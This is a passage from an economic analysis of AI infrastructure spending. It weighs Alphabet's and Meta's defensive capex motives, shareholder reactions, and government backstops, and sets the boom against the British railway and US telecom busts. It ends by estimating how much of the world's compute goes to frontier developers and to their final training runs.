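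The estimate depends on how much of the profit AI threatens. People may switch from Google Search to a chatbot, but a chatbot is a poor substitute for YouTube. If Search is as profitable as the rest of Google Services, it earns about $103 billion a year, and a year's capex would have to lower the risk of losing that profit by 23 percentage points to be worthwhile. If all Google Services profit is threatened and would otherwise grow 5% a year, it is worth $2.2 trillion, and a reduction of 9 percentage points would be enough.

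Alphabet also doesn't need a defensive reason for all of its capex, because data centres that serve cloud customers may pay for themselves. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's operating income at $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier.

Meta's position is similar. Its operating income would have been $22.9 billion in the third quarter without a large legal settlement, while its capex was $34.9 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. At the same 12% return, Meta's profit is worth about $760 billion. To pay off, the roughly $140 billion that Meta plans to spend in 2026 would have to lower the chance of losing that profit by 18 percentage points. Meta's advertising business earns somewhat more than these profit figures, which include losses on virtual reality.

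For both companies, fear of losing the existing business could justify a few years of capex at today's level, but not 70% annual growth for long. At that rate, Alphabet's capex would reach about $580 billion in 2028, more than three and a half times what Google Services now earns in a year. Defensive motives fit a plateau in spending much better than continued growth, although the stock of compute could still grow severalfold during a plateau.

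### Gains inside existing products

AI can also make the business a company is defending more profitable. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that AI features had brought the fastest growth in search queries in five years. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that queries in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, are about three times as long as traditional ones. Search revenue rose 12%. Sharma and Kyal (2026), analysts at S&P Global, credit AI with improving Meta's ad targeting and increasing the time people spend on its apps.

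Counts of AI revenue usually miss these gains because the customer is buying an advertisement, not an AI product. The missing amount could be significant. Google's Search revenue and Meta's total revenue together grew by about $20 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, or $80 billion annualized. This money goes directly to companies that own data centres. Gartner estimates that data centre owners get at most 30% of what customers pay for AI products, so customers would have to spend about $270 billion on those products for the owners to receive $80 billion.

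Even if AI caused all of that growth, it would close only about a seventh of the roughly $1.9 trillion gap between today's AI revenue and the revenue Bain's ratio requires. AI probably caused much less, since both advertising businesses were growing before chatbots existed. Neither company publishes an estimate of AI's share.

AI may also reduce what Google earns from each search. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that growth in paid clicks slowed to 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, while the price per click rose 4%. So people are searching more, but clicks on advertisements are growing more slowly. *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (TechSpot, 2026) links the October fall in Alphabet's shares to the difficulty of making money from AI search. If an AI answer earns less than a page of links, Google could keep all its users and still lose some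 of the profit its defensive spending was meant to protect.

### What executives have said

Pichai gave the best-known statement of the defensive case in July 2024, when he told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (quoted in Dubach, 2026, *AI Capex Arms Race*). In September 2025, Zuckerberg used the same reasoning when he said that being late to superintelligence would be worse than wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars, but his remark was more about gaining superintelligence than about protecting Meta's advertising.

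By 2026 executives were talking less about insurance and more about customers they couldn't serve. In February Pichai expected Google to be short of capacity all year (Fortune, 2026). In July Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company was "still in a supply-constrained environment" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In October Zuckerberg said that "our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). These are claims that capex earns an ordinary return. If executives believe them, they need a defensive motive less, but they would also have less reason to keep spending if sales disappointed.

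Executives have an interest in defending budgets they have already approved, so none of these statements proves much about their motives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees more danger in overinvesting. Dubach quotes a February 2026 interview in which Amodei said that a company that bought compute for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion would go bankrupt. A forecast that was right about AI but a year too early could also bankrupt the company. Pichai and Amodei may both be right about their own companies. Google can cover the losses from a bad investment with advertising profit, while Anthropic has no older business that could cover its losses or that it needs to defend.

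### Why one company's restraint depends on its rivals

Suppose two companies each earn $100 billion a year from an existing business, and each can spend $20 billion a year on AI. If only one spends, that company takes $30 billion of profit from the other. If both spend, neither takes any profit from the other. The table shows what a company earns in each case.

| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
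|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | $100 billion | $70 billion |
| **Company spends** | $110 billion | $80 billion |

Spending is worth an extra $10 billion whatever the rival does, so both companies spend and both earn $80 billion. They would each earn $100 billion if they could agree to stop, but an agreement between competitors to limit investment could break competition law. Dubach applies the same reasoning to company boards, arguing that a board that slows down is betting that AI matters less than its rivals think, and that most boards don't want to make that bet.

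Technology companies seem to watch each other's spending. Fortune reported that Alphabet announced a large increase in its 2026 capex one week after Meta said it would nearly double its own. The timing alone doesn't show that Alphabet was reacting to Meta, since both companies report results at about the same time every quarter and plan their budgets well before then.

The result changes if AI can move less profit between companies. If a company that spends alone takes only $10 billion from its rival, it earns $90 billion by spending and $100 billion by holding back. Each company then does better by holding back, even if it expects the other to spend.

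Whether defensive spending would continue through a revenue gap depends on why AI revenue is low. If people don't find AI very useful, chatbots won't draw many users away from Google, and the defensive reason to spend largely disappears. If people use AI constantly but pay little for it, the threat to older businesses grows even while revenue stays low, so defensive spending would continue. Consumer AI looks more like the second case, since Google's Gemini app alone has a billion users.

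### How shareholders react to restraint

In February 2023, before the current boom, Meta lowered its planned capex for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, partly by switching to cheaper data-centre designs. Its shares rose 23% the next day. Meta had also announced a $40 billion share buyback and better sales than analysts expected, so the cut explains only part of the rise.

Since then the largest companies have mostly raised their spending plans, but shareholders have favored the more restrained ones. In July 2026 Alphabet raised its planned capex by $15 billion, and its shares fell more than 7% (Jander, *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells*, 2026). A week later Microsoft reported steady capex and strong growth at Azure, its cloud business, and its shares rose 9% (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth*, 2026).

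Microsoft's shares rose again in October, after late deliveries had pushed some of its spending into later quarters. *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes relief at the company's cash flow. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Azure had also grown 48%, which may have contributed to the rise.

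Shareholders sometimes accept higher spending. Meta raised the low end of its capex forecast by $5 billion in October, and its shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading because revenue had grown 26%. A year earlier revenue had also grown 26%, but Meta's shares fell on its spending plans, according to Newsday. The reaction seems to depend on what else the company reports and what investors already expected.

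Many professional investors would welcome less spending. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers. The share who thought companies were overinvesting exceeded the share who thought the opposite by 38 percentage points, a record. In the same survey, 52% thought that one or more of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure would cut spending plans in the next six months.

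But shareholders also punish companies that fall behind. On Alphabet's July call, analysts asked Pichai why the next Gemini model was late and whether Google had given up the lead to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. An executive who cuts capex may raise the share price this quarter but face harder questions about the company's models next year.

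A cut by one large company would also hurt the companies that depend on its orders. On October 30, 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell 11% and Nebius's fell 9%. *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (Moadel, 2026) attributes this to spending signals from Microsoft and Alphabet, which left traders wondering who would pay if the biggest buyers spent less. The whole market fell that day, so the signals were not the only cause. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius already pay high interest rates, so they would struggle to replace a hyperscaler's spending.

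### The dispute over a federal backstop

Governments may want to lead in AI for military or economic reasons that don't depend on AI companies' sales. They could pay for compute directly, reduce its cost through tax breaks, or guarantee loans.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the US government might provide a backstop for the financing of AI chips. Critics took this as a request for taxpayers to cover a private company's losses. Friar then said that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her use of the word had confused the point.

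David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

Sacks's argument works better for the failure of one company than for the industry-wide revenue shortfall that the revenue-gap argument describes. In such a shortfall, all five developers would lose funding at once, and a government that cared about AI leadership would have a stronger reason to step in.

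Guarantees let a government support much more investment than it pays for. Suppose it guaranteed $500 billion of data-centre debt, a fifth of the debt defaulted, and lenders would otherwise lose 60% of the defaulted amount. The guarantee would cost $60 billion. If a slump caused half the debt to default, it would cost $150 billion, and the government would have to pay when the AI industry was least popular.

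In October 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. With such a credit, a company could buy 54% more equipment for the same net cost (1 ÷ 0.65). The subsidy would be about $175 billion a year on $500 billion of spending, but it would raise investment by less than the industry has recently added in a single year.

### Whether states could replace private money

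Bain (2025) thinks governments could not pay for the expansion themselves, because the $500 billion of yearly capex in its calculation "far exceeds any anticipated or imagined government subsidies". Private spending has since passed that figure. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at as much as $828 billion, close to the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year.

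The table compares that $828 billion with several sums of public money. The Apollo and Gulf rows are hypothetical.

| Public money | Amount | Share of $828 billion |
|---|---|---|
| US grants for chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022, in total | $39 billion | 5% |
| Chinese government spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, as Bank of America estimated | $56 billion | 7% |
| A US programme as large as Apollo, relative to GDP, per year | $244 billion | 29% |
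| 5% of the assets of Gulf sovereign funds, per year | About $250 billion | 30% |

US chip grants so far equal about two and a half weeks of the five companies' capex, and the government is paying them out over several years. The government made most of its final awards more than two years after Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, whereas private funders can cut their budgets within a quarter.

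Gulf states can decide faster. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, and Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Gulf funds hold roughly $5 trillion, but they have already invested most of it, partly in American technology shares. To put another $250 billion a year into AI after a crash, they would have to sell assets at low prices. They also want a return, so a long revenue gap would discourage them as it would other investors.

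Chinese state money goes mainly to Chinese chip makers, data centres and developers. It wouldn't replace money that investors withdrew from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could keep Chinese compute growing while American growth slowed. That might lead the US government to spend more.

Bain is therefore probably right that governments won't pay for the whole industry. An $828 billion programme would cost about 2.7% of US GDP, more than three times Apollo's share, at a time when many American voters oppose new data centres. But a government that only wanted to keep frontier AI advancing wouldn't have to replace all that spending. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $244 billion would build about 6.4 gigawatts a year, more than three times OpenAI's entire capacity in 2025. Public money on that scale could keep one or two developers growing quickly even if commercial data-centre construction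 collapsed.

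## What happened to capacity when earlier investment booms outran revenue

Premise 3 of the revenue-gap argument is that funders stop raising spending when revenue stays too low. The AI boom hasn't ended, so it can't settle whether this is true, but two older booms offer better evidence. Investors in British railways in the 1840s and American telecommunications in the late 1990s built far ahead of demand, and in both cases spending eventually fell by well over half.

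Both cases ended badly, which is partly why people remember them. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compares AI with canals, railways, electrification and the dotcom boom. Each began with a real breakthrough and ended with falling investment and a recession. Because every boom on this list ended in a bust, the list can show how busts unfold but not how likely one is.

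### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and Parliament approved nearly 9,800 more over the next five years. Private investors paid for almost all the construction. They put down a small deposit on each share and paid the rest when the companies called for it during construction. Investment rose from £5 million in 1844 to a peak of £43.9 million in 1847, or 7.3% of GDP, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). By comparison, the five hyperscalers' AI spending in 2026 is about 1.7% of US GDP.

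The new lines cost about 50% more to build than their promoters had projected. Revenue was 30% to 40% lower than projected, and running costs took half of it instead of 40%. A line expected to bring in £100 a year and spend £40 on running costs would return the 7% that promoters officially projected if it cost about £860 to build. If it instead brought in £65, spent half of that on running costs and cost £1,290 to build, it would return 2.5%. The national totals give almost the same return, since half of the railways' revenue in 1850 was 2.6% of the capital invested in them.

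A few observers warned of a railway mania in 1844, and many more did in 1845. Railway shares peaked in July 1845 and fell 64% over the next four years. Yet investment more than tripled between 1845 and 1847. Companies had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. Many people also blamed falling share prices on the constant calls for cash, and expected prices to recover once construction stopped.

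Most critics worried that railways would take too much capital from the rest of the economy. Hardly anyone in 1845 and 1846 asked publicly whether enough people would use the new lines. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey showing that the industry as a whole would make meagre profits, and in 1847 revenue per mile fell 14%. Investment fell in 1848. Spending therefore continued for three or four years after the first warnings, but for only about a year after there was good evidence of weak revenue.

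By 1850 investment was 70% below its peak, and it stayed near £10 million a year for most of the 1850s. The network still grew, from 3,945 miles in 1847 to 6,621 in 1850 and 10,433 in 1860. Revenue per mile, a rough measure of how heavily people used the lines, didn't return to its 1845 level until 1856.

*Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) found that historians of bubbles were less optimistic than the popular account of Britain's railway boom, in which investors lost their money but the country got its railways.

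### American telecommunications, 1996–2003

After Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, carriers rushed to build networks for the internet. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Doms's study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that the capex of publicly traded carriers rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. The 2000 figure was about 1.2% of US GDP. Between 1996 and 2000 the length of the country's fibre-optic routes more than doubled, to 320,000 miles.

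The shortfall is easier to measure in traffic than in dollars. Carriers and analysts repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or growing at least eightfold a year. It was doubling about once a year. A carrier that believed traffic was doubling even every four months would have expected it to grow 64-fold in two years, when it actually grew about fourfold. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, traces the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the carrier WorldCom. People familiar with UUNet said it routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic.

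Better technology made the telecom glut worse. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the amount of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew only fourfold. AI companies face a milder version of this risk, because better algorithms let existing chips serve more customers.

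Bandwidth prices fell 65% a year for two years, so a carrier whose traffic doubled in a year would still have earned 30% less. But total revenue from telecom services kept rising, helped by mobile phones, and the crash mainly hit equipment suppliers. British railway revenue also rose every year through the railway bust. AI investment could therefore fall even while AI revenue rises, if that revenue is still too low to justify what investors have paid.

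Doubts were public by 1998, when Odlyzko and a colleague estimated that internet traffic was growing about 100% a year. Capex rose for two more years, then fell 25% in 2001. By 2002 it was $49 billion, 60% below the peak. The new local carriers cut their capex by nearly 80% in those two years, and the companies building long-distance networks cut theirs by more. Total capex recovered slightly in 2003, to more than $55 billion.

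Dreazen reports that carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre in the ground in 2002. That figure overstates the waste because, as Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* explains, fibre is a small part of the cost of a working system, so it makes sense to lay plenty of spare. The magazine cites an estimate that traffic was 5% to 15% of what fully equipped networks could carry, which is still very low.

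### The delay and the depth

| | British railways | US telecommunications |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts become public | 1844–45 | 1998 |
| Spending peaks | 1847 | 2000 |
| Below peak after one year | 25% | 25% |
| After two years | 44% | 60% |
| After three years | 70% | About 55% |

In both cases, spending first fell about three years after doubts became public. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and dating when doubts became public is a matter of judgement.

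Share prices were a much less consistent warning. Railway investment kept rising for about two years after shares peaked, while telecom capex fell within a year of the Nasdaq's peak in March 2000. If the Nasdaq's October 2026 record turned out to be the peak of the AI boom, AI capex would first fall in 2027 if it followed the telecom timing, or in 2029 if it followed the railway timing.

Financing probably explains much of the difference. Railway shareholders had already agreed to pay for construction when they bought their shares, while many telecom companies had to keep raising new money. In AI, Anthropic's non-cancelable compute contracts are a little like those shareholders' commitments, while neoclouds that must refinance their debt are more like the telecom companies.

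*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, models AI investment as a contest for a few dominant positions. In the model, a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and early commitments funded by debt make a bust more likely. The railway boom was much larger relative to the economy than the telecom boom, and spending fell further after it, which is consistent with the model.

### The same falls applied to compute

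Railway tracks and fibre last for decades, so most of the capacity remains even after a deep cut in spending, but AI chips lose their value in years. The table shows how much the stock of compute would grow in three years if AI spending peaked and then followed each historical path. As before, the estimates assume spending grew 70% a year before the peak and price-performance keeps improving 30% a year.

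| Spending after the peak | Stock after three years, no chips retired | Stock after three years, chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as telecom capex did | 2.5 times the start | 1.6 times |
| Falls as railway investment did | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Boom continues | 10.8 times | 10.8 times |

If chips last three years, the stock of chips stops growing in the third year if investment falls as it did in telecom, and shrinks by 12% if it falls as it did in railways. The railways themselves had 68% more track three years after the peak, even though investment had fallen by 70%.

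The contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks, because an asset can last for decades without anyone using it. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023), an email to a list for network operators, gives the impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried data, because better fibre became available. But some companies pulled the new fibre through empty conduits left over from the boom.

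Data-centre buildings and their power connections could be the AI equivalent of those conduits. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS study (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), uses a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of spending on a new data centre and the equipment inside for the rest. A company that resumed building after a long pause might therefore save up to a quarter of the cost by reusing an old site, if the building suited newer chips.

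Investment recovers sooner from a glut of short-lived assets. If fibre supply and demand were in balance in 1997, capacity was 125 times too large by the end of 2001, and traffic that doubled every year would take seven years to fill it. Network equipment was a smaller problem because there was less excess and it soon became obsolete, as Odlyzko notes in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. A glut of AI chips should also clear within a few years, after which buyers would have a reason to order again.

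### Cheap capacity after bankruptcies

A network survives its owner's bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can also cancel much of the debt that paid for the network, which lets the owner charge less. Dreazen reported in 2002 that carriers leaving bankruptcy without debt might undercut their rivals and push some of them into bankruptcy. Level 3, a carrier whose shares had lost more than 95% of their value, raised $500 million from investors led by Warren Buffett and began buying weaker competitors.

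Something similar could happen with AI. If a buyer got a bankrupt neocloud's chips for 40% of their original cost, it could cut the part of its rental price that covers the chips by 60% and still earn the same return. Ignoring power and staff costs, a developer could then rent up to two and a half times as much compute for the same money.

Cheap compute after a bust would help the developers that survived, but it wouldn't add any chips to the world's stock, and it would discourage companies from buying more. In 2002 there was so much unused fibre that new fibre companies found it almost impossible to raise money, however good their technology. Cheap compute could therefore soften the first year or two of a slump for developers but prolong the slump in construction.

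### Profits and debt

According to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, telecom companies had $650 billion of debt in 2001. That was more than five years of capex at the peak rate, though the debt figure may cover more companies than the capex figure. When prices collapsed, many companies couldn't pay their debts and had to stop building, regardless of what they believed about future demand.

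The AI boom started out differently. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the hyperscalers had long carried less debt than other American companies and had paid for most of their investment from operating cash flow. A company in that position can keep building through several bad years if its managers want to. But private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, was growing quickly. These loans to AI-related companies had risen from almost nothing to more than $200 billion by the start of 2026, and the study projected $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

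By July 2026, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) described AI investment as "increasingly debt-financed". Another BIS study, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, uses the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that mostly stay off companies' balance sheets.

In late 2026, profits could still pay for most of the spending, but not for its growth. If lenders stopped lending, the five hyperscalers as a group could keep capex roughly level by ending dividends and buybacks, an option many telecom companies lacked. Oracle, the neoclouds and the AI developers are much more exposed. A bust that began with lenders would therefore probably be shallower than the telecom bust for the largest companies and just as deep for the others.

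### What followed the warnings of 2023 and 2024

AI's revenue gap has already prompted one round of public warnings. In September 2023 Sequoia estimated that AI companies needed $200 billion of revenue to pay back a year's spending on data centres, and that they were on course to fall $125 billion short. In June 2024 it raised the revenue needed to $600 billion and the shortfall to $500 billion. Hyperscaler capex has grown 70% a year since the first warning, a nearly fivefold increase.

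This shows that a large, well-publicised gap doesn't stop spending quickly when the funders have plenty of cash, though it could still do so eventually. Telecom capex also rose for two years after the 1998 traffic estimate, and railway investment rose for about three years after the first warnings, so both booms looked healthy at a similar stage. Odlyzko notes that sceptics usually predict a crash too early and lose credibility as a bubble grows.

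AI's revenue trends favour continued spending more than those of the railway and telecom booms did. Railway revenue per mile fell before investment did, and bandwidth prices collapsed. By contrast, OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt held steady in 2025, and total AI revenue is growing faster than capex. AI revenue is now roughly $220 billion a year, already more than Sequoia said 2023's spending would need.

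But today's gap is larger relative to the funders' operating cash flow. Sequoia's method requires about two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on data centres, half of what Bain's requires. By Sequoia's method, the five hyperscalers' $525 billion of AI spending in 2026 requires $1.05 trillion of revenue, which leaves a gap of about $830 billion, slightly more than a year of their operating cash flow. If cash flow has grown 23% a year since 2023, the gap in 2023 was about a third of that year's cash flow.

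Britain's earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, is a closer parallel to AI's record so far. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) describes that boom as wildly speculative but profitable. Share prices collapsed in 1837, and reasonable sceptics seemed to have been right, but by 1844 investors were earning more than they would have on government bonds. Yearly investment still fell 56% between 1839 and 1843, so a boom that eventually pays off can include a long slowdown in building.

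Investors in the 1840s remembered this success, but their own boom was about twice the size of the earlier one. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) shows how the earlier success could mislead even a well-informed observer. Mackay had written a famous book about financial manias, but as a newspaper editor in 1845 he assured readers that railways had a "broad and secure" foundation.

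## How much of AI spending goes to frontier developers and training runs

Even if funders cut AI spending as deeply as railway and telecom investors once did, most of the cut might fall on companies that don't train leading models. Premise 4 of the revenue-gap argument is that the cut will reach frontier developers. That depends on how much of total AI capex pays for their compute, how much of that compute they use for R&D, and how much of the R&D compute goes into the largest training run.

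### From total spending to one training run

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach an annualized $1 trillion during the year. The table compares that figure with OpenAI's compute, because OpenAI has disclosed more about its compute than other developers have.

| | Dollars | H100-equivalents running, end of 2025 | Share of the world's running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI infrastructure | About $1 trillion of capex in 2026 | 12–16 million | 100% |
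| Five best-resourced developers | Unknown | About 6.1 million | 38–51% |
| OpenAI | $16.3 billion in 2025, $50 billion planned for 2026 | 1.7 million | 11–15% |
| OpenAI's R&D | About $8 billion in 2025 | About 0.9 million | 5–7% |
| A hypothetical $500 million training run | $0.5 billion | About 0.11 million for three months | 0.7–1% |

The last row assumes that an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour. A $500 million training run is only 0.05% of $1 trillion, and a $10 billion run would be 1%. On these figures, training could continue even if most other AI spending disappeared.

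But if chips last five years, a three-month run needs a cluster that costs about 20 times as much as the run. The cluster for a $500 million run therefore costs 1% of a year's capex, and the cluster for a $10 billion run costs 20%.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the largest training cluster will cost about $200 billion in 2030 if past trends continue. It projects $30 billion if AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, and about $1 trillion if investors become convinced that widespread automation is close. If total capex were flat at $1 trillion a year, the $30 billion cluster would take only 3% of one year's spending. One developer could get the $200 billion cluster only by taking a fifth of a year's purchases or by building it over several years.

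### The developers' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimated in May that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%, and the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller language-model developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, robotics, biology, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

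The OpenAI figure is based on the company's statement that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix that Nvidia sold, and calculates that this much power can run 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks this by dividing OpenAI's cloud bill by rental prices, which gives a similar 1.64 million. OpenAI's share of all running chips also depends on how long buyers take to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

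The evidence on the other developers is weaker. Anthropic's figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but Epoch AI had to guess how much of each half Google DeepMind uses. It also had to guess how Meta divides its chips between frontier AI and recommending content. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

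| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. The 51% is slightly too high, because slower installation would also mean Google and Meta had fewer chips running. OpenAI and Anthropic together come to 18–24%, a little above the range from May. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as a quarter.

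The two companies' share is probably higher now. Their plans and outside forecasts pointed to roughly fourfold growth in their compute during 2026. If they achieved that while the world's stock of compute grew 2.5- to 3-fold, a 20% share would have risen to 27–32%.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on R&D and half on inference. In 2024, R&D took about $5 billion of $6.8 billion, or nearly three-quarters. R&D spending rose about 1.6-fold from 2024 to 2025, while inference spending more than quadrupled. Serving customers was already slowing the growth of R&D compute, even though funding was plentiful.

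Most R&D compute goes to work other than the final training of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024, or 9.6% of its R&D compute spending. That total covers all the models it released, so any single run cost less. The other 90% paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

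Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, published their R&D compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs from the number of operations in each run, the chips' probable utilization, and rental prices. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or about 12% at MiniMax without its video models. Final runs make up a larger share of operations than of spending because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

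There is no equally good breakdown for 2026. Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, but press accounts of the company's IPO filing differ on the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion for R&D compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a lower figure for all of Anthropic's compute, so the $9.7 billion may include R&D costs other than compute.

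Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because researchers now use finished models in their work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month.

If R&D takes half of a developer's compute and final training runs take 10% of that, final runs use about 5% of the total. The developer could make its final runs four times as large without any new chips by cutting the compute for its other R&D by a third. This could keep training runs growing at recent rates for about a year, but developers rely on experiments to find out what is worth training, so the larger runs might produce less improvement.

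### Growing by taking a larger share

A developer's compute can also grow faster than the industry's if the developer uses chips that would otherwise go to others. Epoch AI calls the remaining room for such growth "headroom". In its example, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's.

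The general formula is:

years of headroom = ln(largest possible share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

The table shows how long it would take OpenAI and Anthropic to use all the world's compute, starting from a 30% share, which is roughly what they may have now. The last column is close to the average growth over four years of flat spending.

| Developers' yearly growth | World grows 3-fold | World grows 2.5-fold | World grows 1.5-fold |
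|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 3-fold | Never | 6.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 2-fold | Never | Never | 4.2 years |

Headroom therefore helps a fast-growing developer least when the industry slows down. If total spending levelled off now, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep quadrupling their compute annually for little more than a year, or doubling it annually for about four years. Those figures assume the two companies could take all the world's compute, which they won't. If other users kept 40%, annual doubling could last only 2.4 years, and annual quadrupling less than nine months.

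The calculation also wrongly treats the two growth rates as independent. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 40% of the large cloud companies' contracted revenue, so their orders are a large part of why capex is rising.

### Why a larger share is hard to get

Cloud companies have already promised much of the remaining compute to other customers, often for about five years. Some of the other uses are very profitable. Meta's recommendation systems support an advertising business with more than $200 billion in annual revenue, and early in 2025 Meta said most of that year's capex would go to its core business. A company is unlikely to give up chips that already earn money so that a developer can do a larger training run.

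Developers have nevertheless taken compute from others quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equalled nearly a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and the deal required no new chips. By October Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

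Compute bought at short notice is expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October, for 110,000 chips. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, that is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, roughly three times what Epoch AI thinks Meta paid under long contracts signed in 2025. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, largely because of its short-term contracts.

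Renting also leaves developers exposed to their suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic in AI and, according to the filing, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Long contracts give some protection. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, over three times Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025. But the contract helps only if Amazon builds that capacity, which requires capex.

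Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab can increase their compute without renting it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 46% of Google's running compute at the end of 2025. Even if Google stopped buying chips, DeepMind could double its compute by taking the rest, though Google would lose its cloud customers and damage its advertising business. Raising DeepMind's share from 46% to 60% would give it 30% more compute.

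### Research depends on paying customers

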